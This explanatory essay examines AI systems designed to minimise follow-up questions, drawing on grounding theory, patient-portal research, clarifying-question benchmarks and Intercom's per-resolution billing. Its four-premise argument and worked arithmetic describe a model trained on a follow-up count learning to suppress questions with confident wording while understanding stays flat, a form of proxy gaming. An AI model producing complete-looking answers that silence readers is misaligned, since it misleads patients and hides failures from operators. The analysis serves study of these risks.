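# AI answers designed to reduce follow-up questions, and their effect on understanding

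## The problem and the terms it needs

Developers design some AI systems to finish an exchange in one answer, through training, standing instructions, or contracts that pay the vendor for each closed case. These systems ask the user few or no questions before answering, and their operators tend to treat a user who asks nothing afterwards as satisfied. It is unclear whether such answers help people understand more or only lead them to ask fewer questions. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from linguistics, research on how patients read medical documents, and tests of language models, the programs that generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

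In an invented case, a patient with high blood pressure asks her clinic about a tablet her doctor has just prescribed. She writes through the patient portal, the secure website where patients see results and exchange messages with staff. An AI system writes the reply, which is long and tidy, with headings for what the medicine does, how to take it, side effects and when to call. Under the second heading, the system writes that the new medicine replaces her current antihypertensive. She doesn't connect that word with the white tablets she has taken for years and knows by their brand name, so she takes both. She asks no further questions because the reply seems complete to her. The exchange looks perfect in the clinic's records, which show one message, one reply and no further contact.

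The details of this example are ordinary. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 366 American studies and lists medication among the common topics of portal messages. It also reports that AI drafts are generally longer than clinicians' own replies. In the live pilots it covers, clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it, so a clinician would usually have read a message like this one before the patient did.

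### Two kinds of question

A clarifying question is one the AI system asks the user, before or instead of answering, to learn what the user wants or what situation they are in. A follow-up question is one the reader asks the AI system or the clinician after the answer. The exchange about the blood pressure tablet contained neither. The AI system might have asked, "Which tablets do you take now, and what is the name on the box?", and the reader might have asked, "Do I stop the white ones?"

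An AI system can ask more clarifying questions at the start to reduce follow-up messages later. Liu, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language model to guide patients to create efficient and comprehensive*, had models ask patients questions about their draft messages, with the aim that the clinician would have everything needed to reply once. They cite an earlier count in which about 30% of message threads ran to three or more messages. When one patient's message asked for "a new prescription for 90" without naming the drug, the team's own model asked which medication it was and at what dose. This was a feasibility study that did not test whether such questions reduce later messages. Five physicians rated questions written for seven old threads, and no patient answered any of them. The physicians rated the clinicians' original questions the least complete, at 1.9 on a five-point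 scale, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 for the three model versions.

Conversely, a system that never asks clarifying questions may guess wrong about what the user needs, and the user then has to come back repeatedly to get a usable answer. "Fewer questions" is therefore an ambiguous target unless it specifies whether the questions are the user's or the system's. Labels in the literature add to the ambiguity because Liu and colleagues call their models' questions "follow-up questions", although they are clarifying questions in the sense used here.

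### Grounding

In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) give the standard account of grounding, the process by which people in conversation establish that they have understood one another well enough to go on. On their model, each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, which completes the contribution. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that he had not managed to ask his question until she showed that she had understood it.

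Understanding is never perfect, so people settle for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is stricter when the stakes are higher. For example, a listener needs to repeat a telephone number word for word but only needs to nod at gossip.

Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, because people who watched only for signs of trouble, such as a puzzled look or a "what?", would accept far too much. The most common forms of positive evidence are acknowledgments ("uh huh"), an appropriate next turn (an answer that fits the question) and unbroken attention. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan makes the same point about people who arrange a meeting by email, where the sender has to acquire evidence that the message got through as intended. The clinic in the patient's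 case had no such evidence, only an absence of complaint.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that speakers and listeners try to minimize their joint effort, meaning the work both of them do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. Often a rough utterance that the listener helps to repair takes the least effort. In email, handing over the turn is slow and takes more effort, and Clark and Brennan observe that people respond by trying to do more within each turn. The long single message is therefore an old adaptation to writing at a distance, and it would be unfair to treat it as a fault peculiar to AI. But a clinic that minimizes the number of turns is not minimizing joint effort in Clark and Brennan's sense, because they count the work until both sides accept that the message has been understood, and a reply that nobody acknowledges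 never reaches that point.

Two people in the same exchange can also hold different standards for what counts as understanding. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood the rules of a game long after the boy is sure he has. The patient, like the boy, is sure she has understood. A clinician at her side might have tested her understanding by asking her to name the tablets she would take the next morning.

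### What counts as understanding

Tested comprehension is what a reader can correctly state, explain or do after reading, as scored by someone else. The patient's answer to that request would be an example. Perceived understanding is how well readers say or feel they have understood. The patient might well give the message the top rating for clarity and still take both tablets, so a survey of satisfied readers cannot replace a test.

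Readability, by contrast, is how easy a text is to read. Researchers usually estimate it with a formula based on sentence length and word length, such as the common Flesch-Kincaid formula, which gives the result as an American school grade. *The Impact of Health Literacy on Surgical Outcomes Following Radical Cystectomy* (Scarpato, Kappa and colleagues, 2016) defines health literacy as a person's ability to obtain, comprehend and act on medical information. In the blood pressure case, the failure is in acting on the information. A text can also be too hard for its readers. *Readability of discharge summaries*, a study of trauma patients, found that the average summary was at a tenth-grade level and that 65% of patients read below the level of their own summary.

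Readability, rated understandability and actual understanding are easy to confuse. William Small and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had 16 primary care physicians rate 344 pairs of replies to real patient messages without knowing which reply came from GPT-4 and which from a clinician. The AI replies scored 9.5% higher for understandability and tone, but they were 38% longer, and a readability formula put them at an eighth-grade level, compared with a sixth-grade level for the clinicians' replies. Neither the ratings nor the formula shows what patients would have understood, since the physicians were judging on their behalf.

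### How a model learns what a good answer looks like

Much of a model's behavior in such an exchange comes from preference training. After the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, developers have it generate two or more answers to the same request, and a human or automated judge picks the better one. Developers typically use many such choices to train a second model that gives each answer a score, called the reward, with preferred answers scoring higher. They then adjust the first model so that its answers earn more reward. (Some methods skip the second model and adjust the first directly from the choices.) If a complete-looking answer beats a single clarifying question in enough of these comparisons, the model learns to answer rather than ask. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found an effect of this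 sort in models of that time: training on preference data reduced the grounding acts in their output. The reward doesn't reflect what the patient does with her tablets the next morning unless somebody finds out.

### Why people want fewer questions

Clinicians have good reason to want fewer patient messages. Jane Long and colleagues at NYU Langone analyzed about 8 billion encounters from 2020 to 2025, recorded in software from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. According to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026), messages written by patients rose from 0.99 to 2.50 a year per active patient. Office visits also rose, from 2.37 to 2.77, and telephone calls fell by only 6%. In NYU Langone's announcement, Dorry Segev, one of the investigators, described clinicians as balancing a digital workload "on top of their traditional clinical workload".

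The growth extends beyond the United States. *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices* reports that the median number of email consultations per practice rose from 42 in 2019 to 3,669 in 2025.

Doctors do some of this work after hours. Robeznieks (2025), in *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up*, describes a study of more than 280,700 American physicians between June 2019 and March 2022. Over that period, primary care doctors' after-hours time in the record system rose from 10.6 to 11.3 hours a week. He also cites a finding that the quarter of physicians who received the most messages had more than six times the odds of burnout of the quarter who received the fewest. That is a correlation, and busy doctors may differ in other ways, but it explains why hospitals take the inbox seriously. Guo and colleagues report that some patients hesitate to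 write for fear of overburdening their clinicians.

So far, AI drafting has not consistently given clinicians the help it was meant to provide. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, reports no drop in clinicians' after-hours work, and the pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed showed inconsistent time savings. If drafts do not reliably reduce the time it takes to answer each message, the obvious alternative is to reduce the number of messages.

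A better first answer also reduces follow-up questions, so there is nothing wrong with trying to reduce them in itself. Mayo Clinic's *Simplified patient dismissal instructions improve patient experience following robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (2021) describes how a team rewrote the sheet that patients take home after prostate surgery, replacing difficult medical terms and lowering the reading level from thirteenth grade to seventh. Messages per patient fell from 2.3 to 1.4, and the share of patients who visited an emergency department fell from 20% to 4%. Readmissions did not change. Choudhry, Younis and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced readability of discharge summaries decreases provider telephone calls and patient readmissions*, found a similar result among 1,072 patients. The share who telephoned after discharge fell from 21.9% to 9.0%, and both calls and readmissions for poorly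 controlled pain became rarer.

Both studies compared patients before and after a change, so something else may have improved in the meantime, and neither tested comprehension. Still, the results are encouraging because emergency visits or readmissions for pain fell along with the calls, which one would not expect if the new sheets had merely discouraged people from asking. A drop in calls alone would have been much weaker evidence, since message counts also fall for reasons unrelated to any answer. For example, *Taming the In-Basket* (Hadeed, Ameling and colleagues, 2025) describes a Michigan clinic that handled 1,342 messages a month per full-time physician, including internal messages. The clinic cut that volume by 16% relative to comparison clinics, largely by writing down which staff member should handle what.

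### The argument in four premises

The number of follow-up questions is a proxy measure, something easy to count that is used in place of the actual goal. The argument against relying on it has four premises, in which "the count" means the share of exchanges that end without a follow-up question.

1. Developers, operators and buyers reward systems for fewer questions. The reward may be a training score or it may be money, as when a customer-service vendor bills for an assumed resolution, a case it counts as solved because the customer left without asking for more help.
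2. Readers who misunderstand often do not ask.
3. Some features of answers suppress questions without improving understanding.
4. Optimizing the count can therefore raise it while understanding stays flat or falls.

A little arithmetic shows how the conclusion would come about. Let *m* be the share of readers who misunderstand an answer, *p* the chance that a reader who misunderstands asks a follow-up question, and *q* the chance that a reader who understands asks one anyway. Then

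share of readers who ask = *m* × *p* + (1 − *m*) × *q*

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 patients get the message about the new tablet, 30 misread it, *p* is 40% and *q* is 10%. Twelve of the 30 ask a question, as do 7 of the other 70, so the clinic gets 19 questions and 18 people take the wrong tablets without asking. If the clinic improves the message so that only 10 misread it, questions fall to 13 and 6 people take the wrong tablets without asking. If it instead keeps the same explanation and adds a confident closing line that halves *p*, questions also fall to 13, but the number of people who take the wrong tablets without asking rises from 18 to 24.

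A clinic that sees only the 13 cannot tell which change it has made. A training process rewarded on that number does not distinguish between the changes either, and it will favor whichever is easier to produce. Asking fewer clarifying questions may make matters worse by raising *m*, since an answer written without knowing what the patient already takes is more likely to miss what she needs.

The argument shows only what can happen, so it is weaker than it may sound. It is compatible with every result from Mayo Clinic and with most quiet readers having understood the answer. It would also fail if some of its premises were false. If *p* were close to 100%, silence would be good evidence of understanding and the count would be a fair measure. If nothing in an answer's wording or layout could lower *p* without also lowering *m*, an optimizer would have no shortcut to find. And if nobody rewarded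 the count, either directly or through judges who prefer answers that look finished, there would be little pressure to look for one.

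## AI systems that answer instead of asking

Judges in preference training can push a model away from clarifying questions without anyone intending it. Suppose a patient takes two tablets every morning, one that she should take late if she forgets it and one that she should skip. She writes to her clinic, "I forgot my tablet this morning. Should I take it now?" The model writes two candidate replies. One tells her to take the tablet now, explains why and adds what to do if she forgets again. The other asks, "Which of your two tablets did you miss?"

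The judge sees only the patient's message and the two candidate replies. The first reply gives advice and reasons, and looks finished. The second gives no advice, and all its value lies in a later reply that the judge never sees. The judge, who is not the patient, may also happen to think of the first tablet, and will then find the first reply correct as well as complete, and pick it. Over many such comparisons, training makes the model ask fewer questions.

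In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that models of the time tended to assume one reading of an ambiguous request because judges who see a single turn favor "complete but presumptuous answers". This was speculation about how developers collect preferences, and they did not test it on human judges. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation in *CollabLLM*.

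### When a question is worth its cost

The judge would be right to prefer the answer if questions cost patients more than they gain. Say that 70% of patients who send this message mean the first tablet and 30% mean the second. Count a right answer as worth 1 and a wrong one as worth 0, and let *c* be what a question costs the patient in time and annoyance, on the same scale. A model that guesses the first tablet is right 70% of the time, so guessing is worth 0.7. If the model asks, the patient names the tablet and gets the right advice, which is worth 1 − *c*. Asking is therefore better whenever *c* is below 0.3. More generally, if *p* is the probability of the likelier reading, the model should

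ask when *c* < 1 − *p*

If asking a question lowers the score by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9 here and beats guessing. The model should guess only when it is more than 90% sure which tablet she means. A judge who sees only one turn would instead give the answer 0.7, or 1 if the judge assumes she means the first tablet, and give the question roughly 0.

Wrong advice about medicines can also do harm. If a wrong answer is worth −*h* instead of 0, guessing is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) × *h*, and the rule becomes

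ask when *c* < (1 − *p*) × (1 + *h*)

Whether a model that is 95% sure of its answer should ask a question first depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is merely useless, asking is worthwhile only when it reduces the value of the exchange by less than 0.05, so the model should not ask a question that reduces it by 0.1. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, that threshold rises to 0.25 and the model should ask, even though the request is no more ambiguous.

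Patients may also reply vaguely or not at all. If the probability of a usable reply is *r*, and the model otherwise uses its guess, the threshold is multiplied by *r*.

The model can also cover both readings in one reply ("if you missed the first tablet, take it now; if you missed the second, wait until tomorrow"). Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reasonable alternative when a request has only a few readings. It saves a turn but makes the message longer, and it only works if the reader can tell which case applies to her, which the patient who did not connect "antihypertensive" with her white tablets could not have done.

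### How often models ask

Shaikh and colleagues compared how often people and the models of 2023 use three types of grounding act: requests for clarification, requests for elaboration (which they call "follow-ups") and plain acknowledgments such as "I see". They took 100 conversations from each of three collections in which one person plays an expert: an emotional supporter, an English teacher or a persuader raising money for charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts' to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support and persuasion conversations, GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification. But people seldom did either, in about 3% of the supporters' turns and 0.3% of the persuaders', so in absolute terms most of the gap came from the other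 two acts.

To trace the cause, the team trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. The first stage, learning to imitate example conversations, made no measurable difference. During the second, preference training, the model agreed less and less with the human experts about where a grounding act belonged, and the correlations between training progress and agreement ranged from −0.70 to −0.89. A likely reason is that 13.77% of the preferred answers in the training data contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones.

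Agreement on timing fell in that experiment. The finished Mistral model asked for clarification in 0.93% of its emotional support messages, against 0.47% before preference training, a difference within the margin of error. In a second family of models, trained on feedback from real people, the number of grounding acts fell by 7% or 12%, depending on the training method. The evidence that preference training made models worse at timing their questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them ask less often.

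When told to ask more, GPT-3.5 asked for elaboration in 42% of its emotional support messages, up from 11% and well above the human supporters' 28%. But it still agreed poorly with people about where to ask.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified something in 6% of theirs. Shaikh and colleagues read this as a failure by the assistants, although in their comparison set of booking tasks, a person playing the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. A more telling difference is that users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with an AI assistant and 3% with a human one. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, since a hotel booking is easier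 to specify than a cover letter, and Shaikh and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets directly.

The AI assistants wrote more instead of asking questions. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. Long answers did not always resolve the request. In one of the logs, users began 10.7% of returning sessions by repairing or rewording a request from the previous half hour, and this figure includes only misunderstandings they noticed.

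The same team built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 real opening requests. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored 96% on requests that called for no question. On requests that did call for one, they asked the appropriate kind of question 2.2% of the time. That figure probably overstates the failure, because the requests were selected by a trained program that predicted, from the opening message alone, whether the user would have to come back. Its predictions scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One request that supposedly needed clarifying was "What causes tailbone pain?", for which a list of common causes seems a fair first answer.

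### What newer models do

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, tested a later generation of models on a benchmark called RegretBench, which appeared in July 2026. Each test begins with an ambiguous question that has a hidden intended reading. The model can ask up to five times, a simulated user replies, and the model then answers. The scoring closely resembles the calculation above:

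reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model settles on the intended reading and 0 if it doesn't. The model receives a penalty that grows with the amount of text it writes, and further penalties for wasteful questions, such as those that miss the ambiguity or come after the meaning is already clear. "Regret" is how far the model falls short of a reference planner that works from the list of possible readings. Normalized regret is 0 if the model does as well as the planner and 1 if it does no better than answering at once.

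| Model | Found the intended reading | Questioning turns | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (reasoning off) | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

K2-V2 almost never asked questions and found the right reading in about two in five cases. K2-Think V2 asked four times on average but still did worse than GPT-4.1, which asked about once. K2-Think V2 also produced so much text that its reward fell far below zero. Llama 4 Scout was as accurate as GPT-4.1 but needed nearly twice as many turns. Even the best model achieved less than half of the planner's gain over answering immediately.

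Most of the models asked about one question per request, which suggests that this generation of models does ask, at least when the ambiguity is plain. For some, stopping at the right time was harder than asking. The quality of the user's replies also mattered, as the factor *r* would suggest. When the simulated users were vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43, and it took almost twice as many turns.

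RegretBench favors asking over guessing because Ta and colleagues removed requests in which one reading clearly dominated and treated the remaining readings as equally likely. When a request has two readings, *p* is therefore always 0.5, the value at which asking helps most. In ordinary use, one reading is often much more likely than the others, so guessing works better than it does on the benchmark. The benchmark also included no Claude models, and its only OpenAI models were GPT-4.1 and two small versions of GPT-5, so its results are weak evidence about the largest models now in use.

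### Drafting replies to patients

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied the same habit in replies to patient messages like the one about blood pressure. They collected about 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and the primary care staff of Dartmouth Health, a large rural health system. They used most of these as training data. For the tests, they had models draft replies to three sets of 100 to 300 messages and compared each draft with a clinician's reply.

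The clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%. Three small open models, used without adaptation, did so in 2% and 5%. Instead, 89% of the models' drafts contained a medical assessment and 82% contained a treatment plan, compared with 34% and 19% for the clinicians.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. The draft was a plausible answer to her message, but even if only one such patient in ten were pregnant, the harm of missing it would justify a question she could answer in a few seconds. With *p* at 0.9 and *h* at 4, asking is better unless the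 burden of the question exceeds half the value of a right answer.

Dartmouth also reports that the AI drafts were often too long. In one test set, only 7% of the content of the unadapted models' drafts matched what the clinician had written, and the clinician would have had to delete the rest to get the same reply.

Several features of the study weaken the contrast. In two of the three test sets, paid clinicians wrote their replies using a guide to the themes of a good response, which included questions about symptoms and medicines. Clinicians working through a full inbox may well ask less. Clinicians' replies also differ a good deal from one another. On the team's scale of matching content, where 1 would mean that a draft needed no edits, one clinician's reply used as a "draft" for another scored 0.24. The best adapted models scored 0.25 and 0.26. As Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for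 Patient Portal Replies* (2026) points out, the study measured how much editing a draft would need, not what happened to patients. The hospital did not use these models on live messages.

When the Dartmouth team trained models to imitate 144,000 real exchanges, questions about symptoms and medicines stayed as rare as before, at 2% each, perhaps because hurried real replies contain few of them. For preference training, the team built pairs of better and worse replies around the themes that clinicians use, including questions. Models trained on those pairs asked about symptoms in 29% of drafts and about medicines in 20%. Preference training therefore doesn't have to discourage questions, since its effect depends on which replies are marked as better.

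### Asking before the patient presses send

The Vanderbilt team that ran the feasibility study of patients' draft messages is developing PAIGE, a system that would ask patients questions while they are still writing. Vanderbilt Health gives the example of a patient who writes, "I think I have another UTI. Do I need antibiotics?" The clinician will probably write back to ask about fever, back pain, blood in the urine and earlier infections. Adam Wright, one of the researchers, notes that such exchanges can take days and that some patients never answer the questions, which leaves their conditions untreated.

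Asking a question before the patient sends her message lowers *c*, because the question takes less effort while she is still at the keyboard than when it arrives two days later. It probably also raises *r*, because she is more likely to answer.

Besides the completeness scores, the feasibility study compared how clear and useful the questions were. According to VUMC, the medical center's news service, questions from the team's own model, CLAIR, were as clear and concise as the care team's and more useful. GPT-4's questions were less clear. The team had not yet tested how the questions affected later messages. Long questionnaires could also lower the message count by discouraging some patients from writing at all.

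### Training models to ask

If judges undervalue questions because they see only one turn, they can be shown another. Zhang and colleagues do this with "double-turn preferences". Several people with different readings of a request each answer the model's clarifying question, see its next reply, and mark whether it is the answer they wanted. For example, of ten patients who missed a tablet, seven might mean the first tablet and three the second. The reply "take it now" would satisfy only the seven. "Which tablet did you miss?" would lead to the right advice for all ten, so it would win the comparison. After a useless question, such as "How long have you been a patient here?", the model would still have to guess, so seven would be satisfied and the result would be a tie. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions.

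The team tested this on factual questions that people had typed into Google, using language models to simulate the users. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well its answers matched what the different users expected. The version of Llama 2 that always answered directly scored 21.1. A version trained to ask questions scored 28.3 when an ordinary one-turn reward model ranked its questions and 32.8 with double-turn preferences. With Llama 3, one-turn ranking lowered the score slightly, from 31.5 without preference training to 30.9, while double-turn preferences raised it to 36.5.

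Some of this gain may not carry over to real users. Scores also rose on questions with only one reading, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2, although there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But GPT-4, which played the user in these tests, had the correct answer in front of it. The team discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have contained hints, and a real person asking a factual question usually can't give such hints.

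The models were worse at judging when to ask than what to ask. The best scores came from models that asked every time. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering scored 24.3, losing most of the gain from asking. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. It was somewhat better at recognizing when a direct answer was enough (61.9% against 55.4%).

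Wu and colleagues look further ahead than one extra turn. In their method, CollabLLM, a second language model simulates the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. Each reply's score is the average score of the conversations that follow it. A conversation's score is the sum of how well it achieved the user's goal and how engaging an AI judge rated it, minus a penalty for the amount of text. A question that saves three rounds of revision can therefore score higher than an immediate draft.

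The CollabLLM paper compared a small Llama model trained this way with the best untrained version, which was instructed to ask questions. Across document writing, coding and mathematics, the trained model improved task performance by 18.5% on average and made conversations 13.3% more efficient. These are relative gains from a low base, since accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The stronger evidence comes from 201 paid participants who wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. Questions evidently need not slow people down, although higher satisfaction does not prove better understanding.

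*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains a small Qwen model on ambiguous booking requests and rewards it directly for asking questions. The model receives points for putting its reasoning and question in the required format, and more points when an AI judge finds the question relevant, clear and specific. The reward does not depend on whether the booking succeeds. Even so, the share of tasks completed rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation length fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, completed 44.1%.

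The choice of training algorithm seems to have mattered little, because a simpler method that learned from pairs of successful and failed conversations reached 45.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The team also tested the model on the same collection of dialogues it had used to build the training data, so the model could perform worse on unfamiliar requests.

A larger worry is that SpeakRL's reward has no penalty for needless questions. A judge who sees only one turn undervalues questions, while a reward for good-looking questions can overvalue them, because neither the judgment nor the reward depends on what the question achieves. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to ask long or repetitive questions to earn more reward. Too many questions would annoy users, and even well-chosen ones might lead people to check the final answer less carefully. CollabLLM's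 penalty for longer text and Zhang and colleagues' rule for ties both partly guard against this. None of the three methods rewards a model for what the user has understood by the end.

### What OpenAI's guidance tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists its principles as of early 2025, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This principle is a guideline, the type of default that is easiest to override. Stating assumptions matters as much as asking questions, since a model that answers "assuming you mean the first tablet" gives the patient a chance to notice the mistake without a further turn.

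The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) applies the idea to models that act on a user's behalf. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. To prevent this, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This resembles the rule with *h*, because a wrong guess that deletes a file is harmful.

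OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records another at the end of October, with clearer guidance on human intent. The phrase "when appropriate" in the 2025 wording doesn't specify how sure a model must be before it answers, or how much a question may burden the user. In practice, both depend on the comparisons and rewards used in training.

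## Counting an unasked follow-up question as success

A vendor can also set its prices so that it earns money when users ask nothing further. Intercom, a software company, charges businesses for each customer query resolved by Fin, its AI customer-service agent. Sher gives the price as $0.99 per resolution in Intercom's help page *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Intercom counts a confirmed resolution if the customer indicates after Fin's last answer that it helped, for example by typing "Ok thanks". It counts an assumed resolution if the customer leaves without asking for more help. According to the pricing page on Fin's website, Intercom can assume a resolution after 24 hours of silence following the last reply.

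A follow-up question counts as a request for more help, just like a request to speak to a person. Intercom can still collect its fee, because it counts the conversation as resolved if Fin answers the question and the customer then stops replying. But Intercom charges at most once per conversation, so a second question earns it nothing extra and gives Fin another chance to fail.

The rule has safeguards. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. It also charges nothing when a customer asks for a human and gets one, or when Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation over. (It does charge for handovers that the business has built into a procedure of its own.)

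These safeguards only work if the customer does something that Fin can detect. The published rule mentions customers who return to the same conversation, but not those who telephone or find the answer on a forum. Sher confirms that the business pays if a customer is frustrated with an answer and leaves. The business can pay even after a customer has asked for a person, because Intercom still counts a resolution if the business has set Fin to collect information before the handover and the customer stops replying at that point.

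bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, complained about a related case on Intercom's customer forum. The writer's company supplies photography equipment to theme parks and museums, where a breakdown means a queue of unhappy visitors. When Fin gave a wrong answer, staff often stepped in before the customer had asked for a person, and Intercom charged for these conversations as assumed resolutions. According to bosbeest, Intercom chose this design because a business could otherwise avoid the fee by interrupting every correct answer. An Intercom engineer replied that stepping in should count as good judgment and passed the complaint on. Sher's page still lists such conversations as resolved.

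Assumed resolution is nonetheless a reasonable compromise for much of customer service. If Intercom charged only for confirmed resolutions, it would earn nothing from satisfied customers who leave without saying so. A customer with a broken printer also finds out within minutes whether the advice worked, and has a good reason to come back if it didn't. Silence is weaker evidence of success in the blood pressure case, because the patient may feel nothing unusual for days after taking both tablets.

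The billing rule also favors answers over clarifying questions. When a customer never replies, Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin guessed at an answer and nothing if it asked a clarifying question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 customers send the same ambiguous request and Fin's best guess is right for 70 of them. Of the other 30, 15 ask for a person and 15 leave without replying. Intercom charges for 85 conversations and earns $84.15. If Fin asks first, 20 customers never reply and the other 80 get the right answer, which earns $79.20. Asking helps ten more customers but earns Intercom about $5 less. Asking would earn more if fewer than ten of the 30 left without replying.

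Sher describes how Intercom bills for Fin but not how it trains Fin, so the example shows an incentive without showing whether it affects Fin's behavior. Businesses that pay for wrong answers also have a reason to read the transcripts and complain, as bosbeest did. A patient portal lacks this check unless somebody asks the patients.

### What studies of AI-drafted replies measured

Researchers who study AI-drafted replies to patients have not generally counted the absence of a follow-up question as a success, but they have not tested whether patients understood the replies either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, all American. Seven took place in live record systems and 16 were simulations. The review groups the outcomes into five categories, and most studies measured outcomes from more than one.

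| Group of outcomes | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality | 14 | Accuracy, completeness, relevance |
| Communication quality | 14 | Empathy, tone, clarity |
| Perception and preference | 12 | Satisfaction, trust, guessing who wrote the reply |
| Use and efficiency | 11 | Share of drafts used, length, time spent |
| Composite judgments | 10 | Usefulness, appropriateness, potential harm |

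All 23 studies asked people to rate something on a scale, and 21 of them included clinicians as participants. Only five studies asked patients or other lay people, who typically rated the tone, gave their preferences or guessed whether a person or an AI system had written the reply. None involved patients who had received an AI-drafted reply during a pilot. Hu and colleagues say future studies should assess comprehension, among other things.

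Lay readers' ratings are a poor substitute for a test. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of one of the 23 studies, Kim and colleagues asked 30 volunteers how satisfied they were with replies from AI systems and from clinicians. The volunteers preferred the AI replies, but their satisfaction didn't necessarily match clinicians' ratings of the information in those replies.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) reviews ten studies, with some overlap. Eight measured empathy. Only one gave readers comprehension questions, and it concerned simplified pathology reports, not replies to messages. In another, Armbruster and colleagues had 64 patients rate answers to 100 real medical questions. The patients could not tell which answers physicians considered potentially harmful, although the physicians found fewer of these among ChatGPT's answers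 than among the human experts'. A patient who rates a harmful answer highly is unlikely to write back and question it.

In hospital logs, counting every thread without a follow-up question as a success would also count patients who never got an answer. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzes how 75 clinicians at a New York health system used AI drafts over about ten months, and overall use was 19.4%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Some of those patients may have had a telephone call instead, or needed no answer.

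More recent work still relies on ratings and time. According to Patient Care Online, the Dartmouth team next plans to measure actual editing time and collect ratings from clinicians and patients.

No published study appears to have run the most direct test, which would be to tune an AI system so that readers ask fewer follow-up questions and then examine what they understood. Mayo Clinic's rewrite of its instructions for prostate surgery patients comes closest, because the team wanted to know whether patients would feel less need to contact staff with questions. But people wrote those instructions, and the team counted messages and visits without testing comprehension. The available evidence on how patients' silence relates to their understanding therefore comes from their conversations with doctors, mostly face to face.

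### Reasons for not asking

The clinic's records look the same whatever the reason a reader asks no follow-up question. Many readers who ask nothing have understood the answer, and for a simple request that is probably the usual reason. Some have misunderstood without noticing, like the patient who takes both blood pressure tablets. Others know that something is unclear but are too embarrassed to say so, give up, or look for the answer elsewhere.

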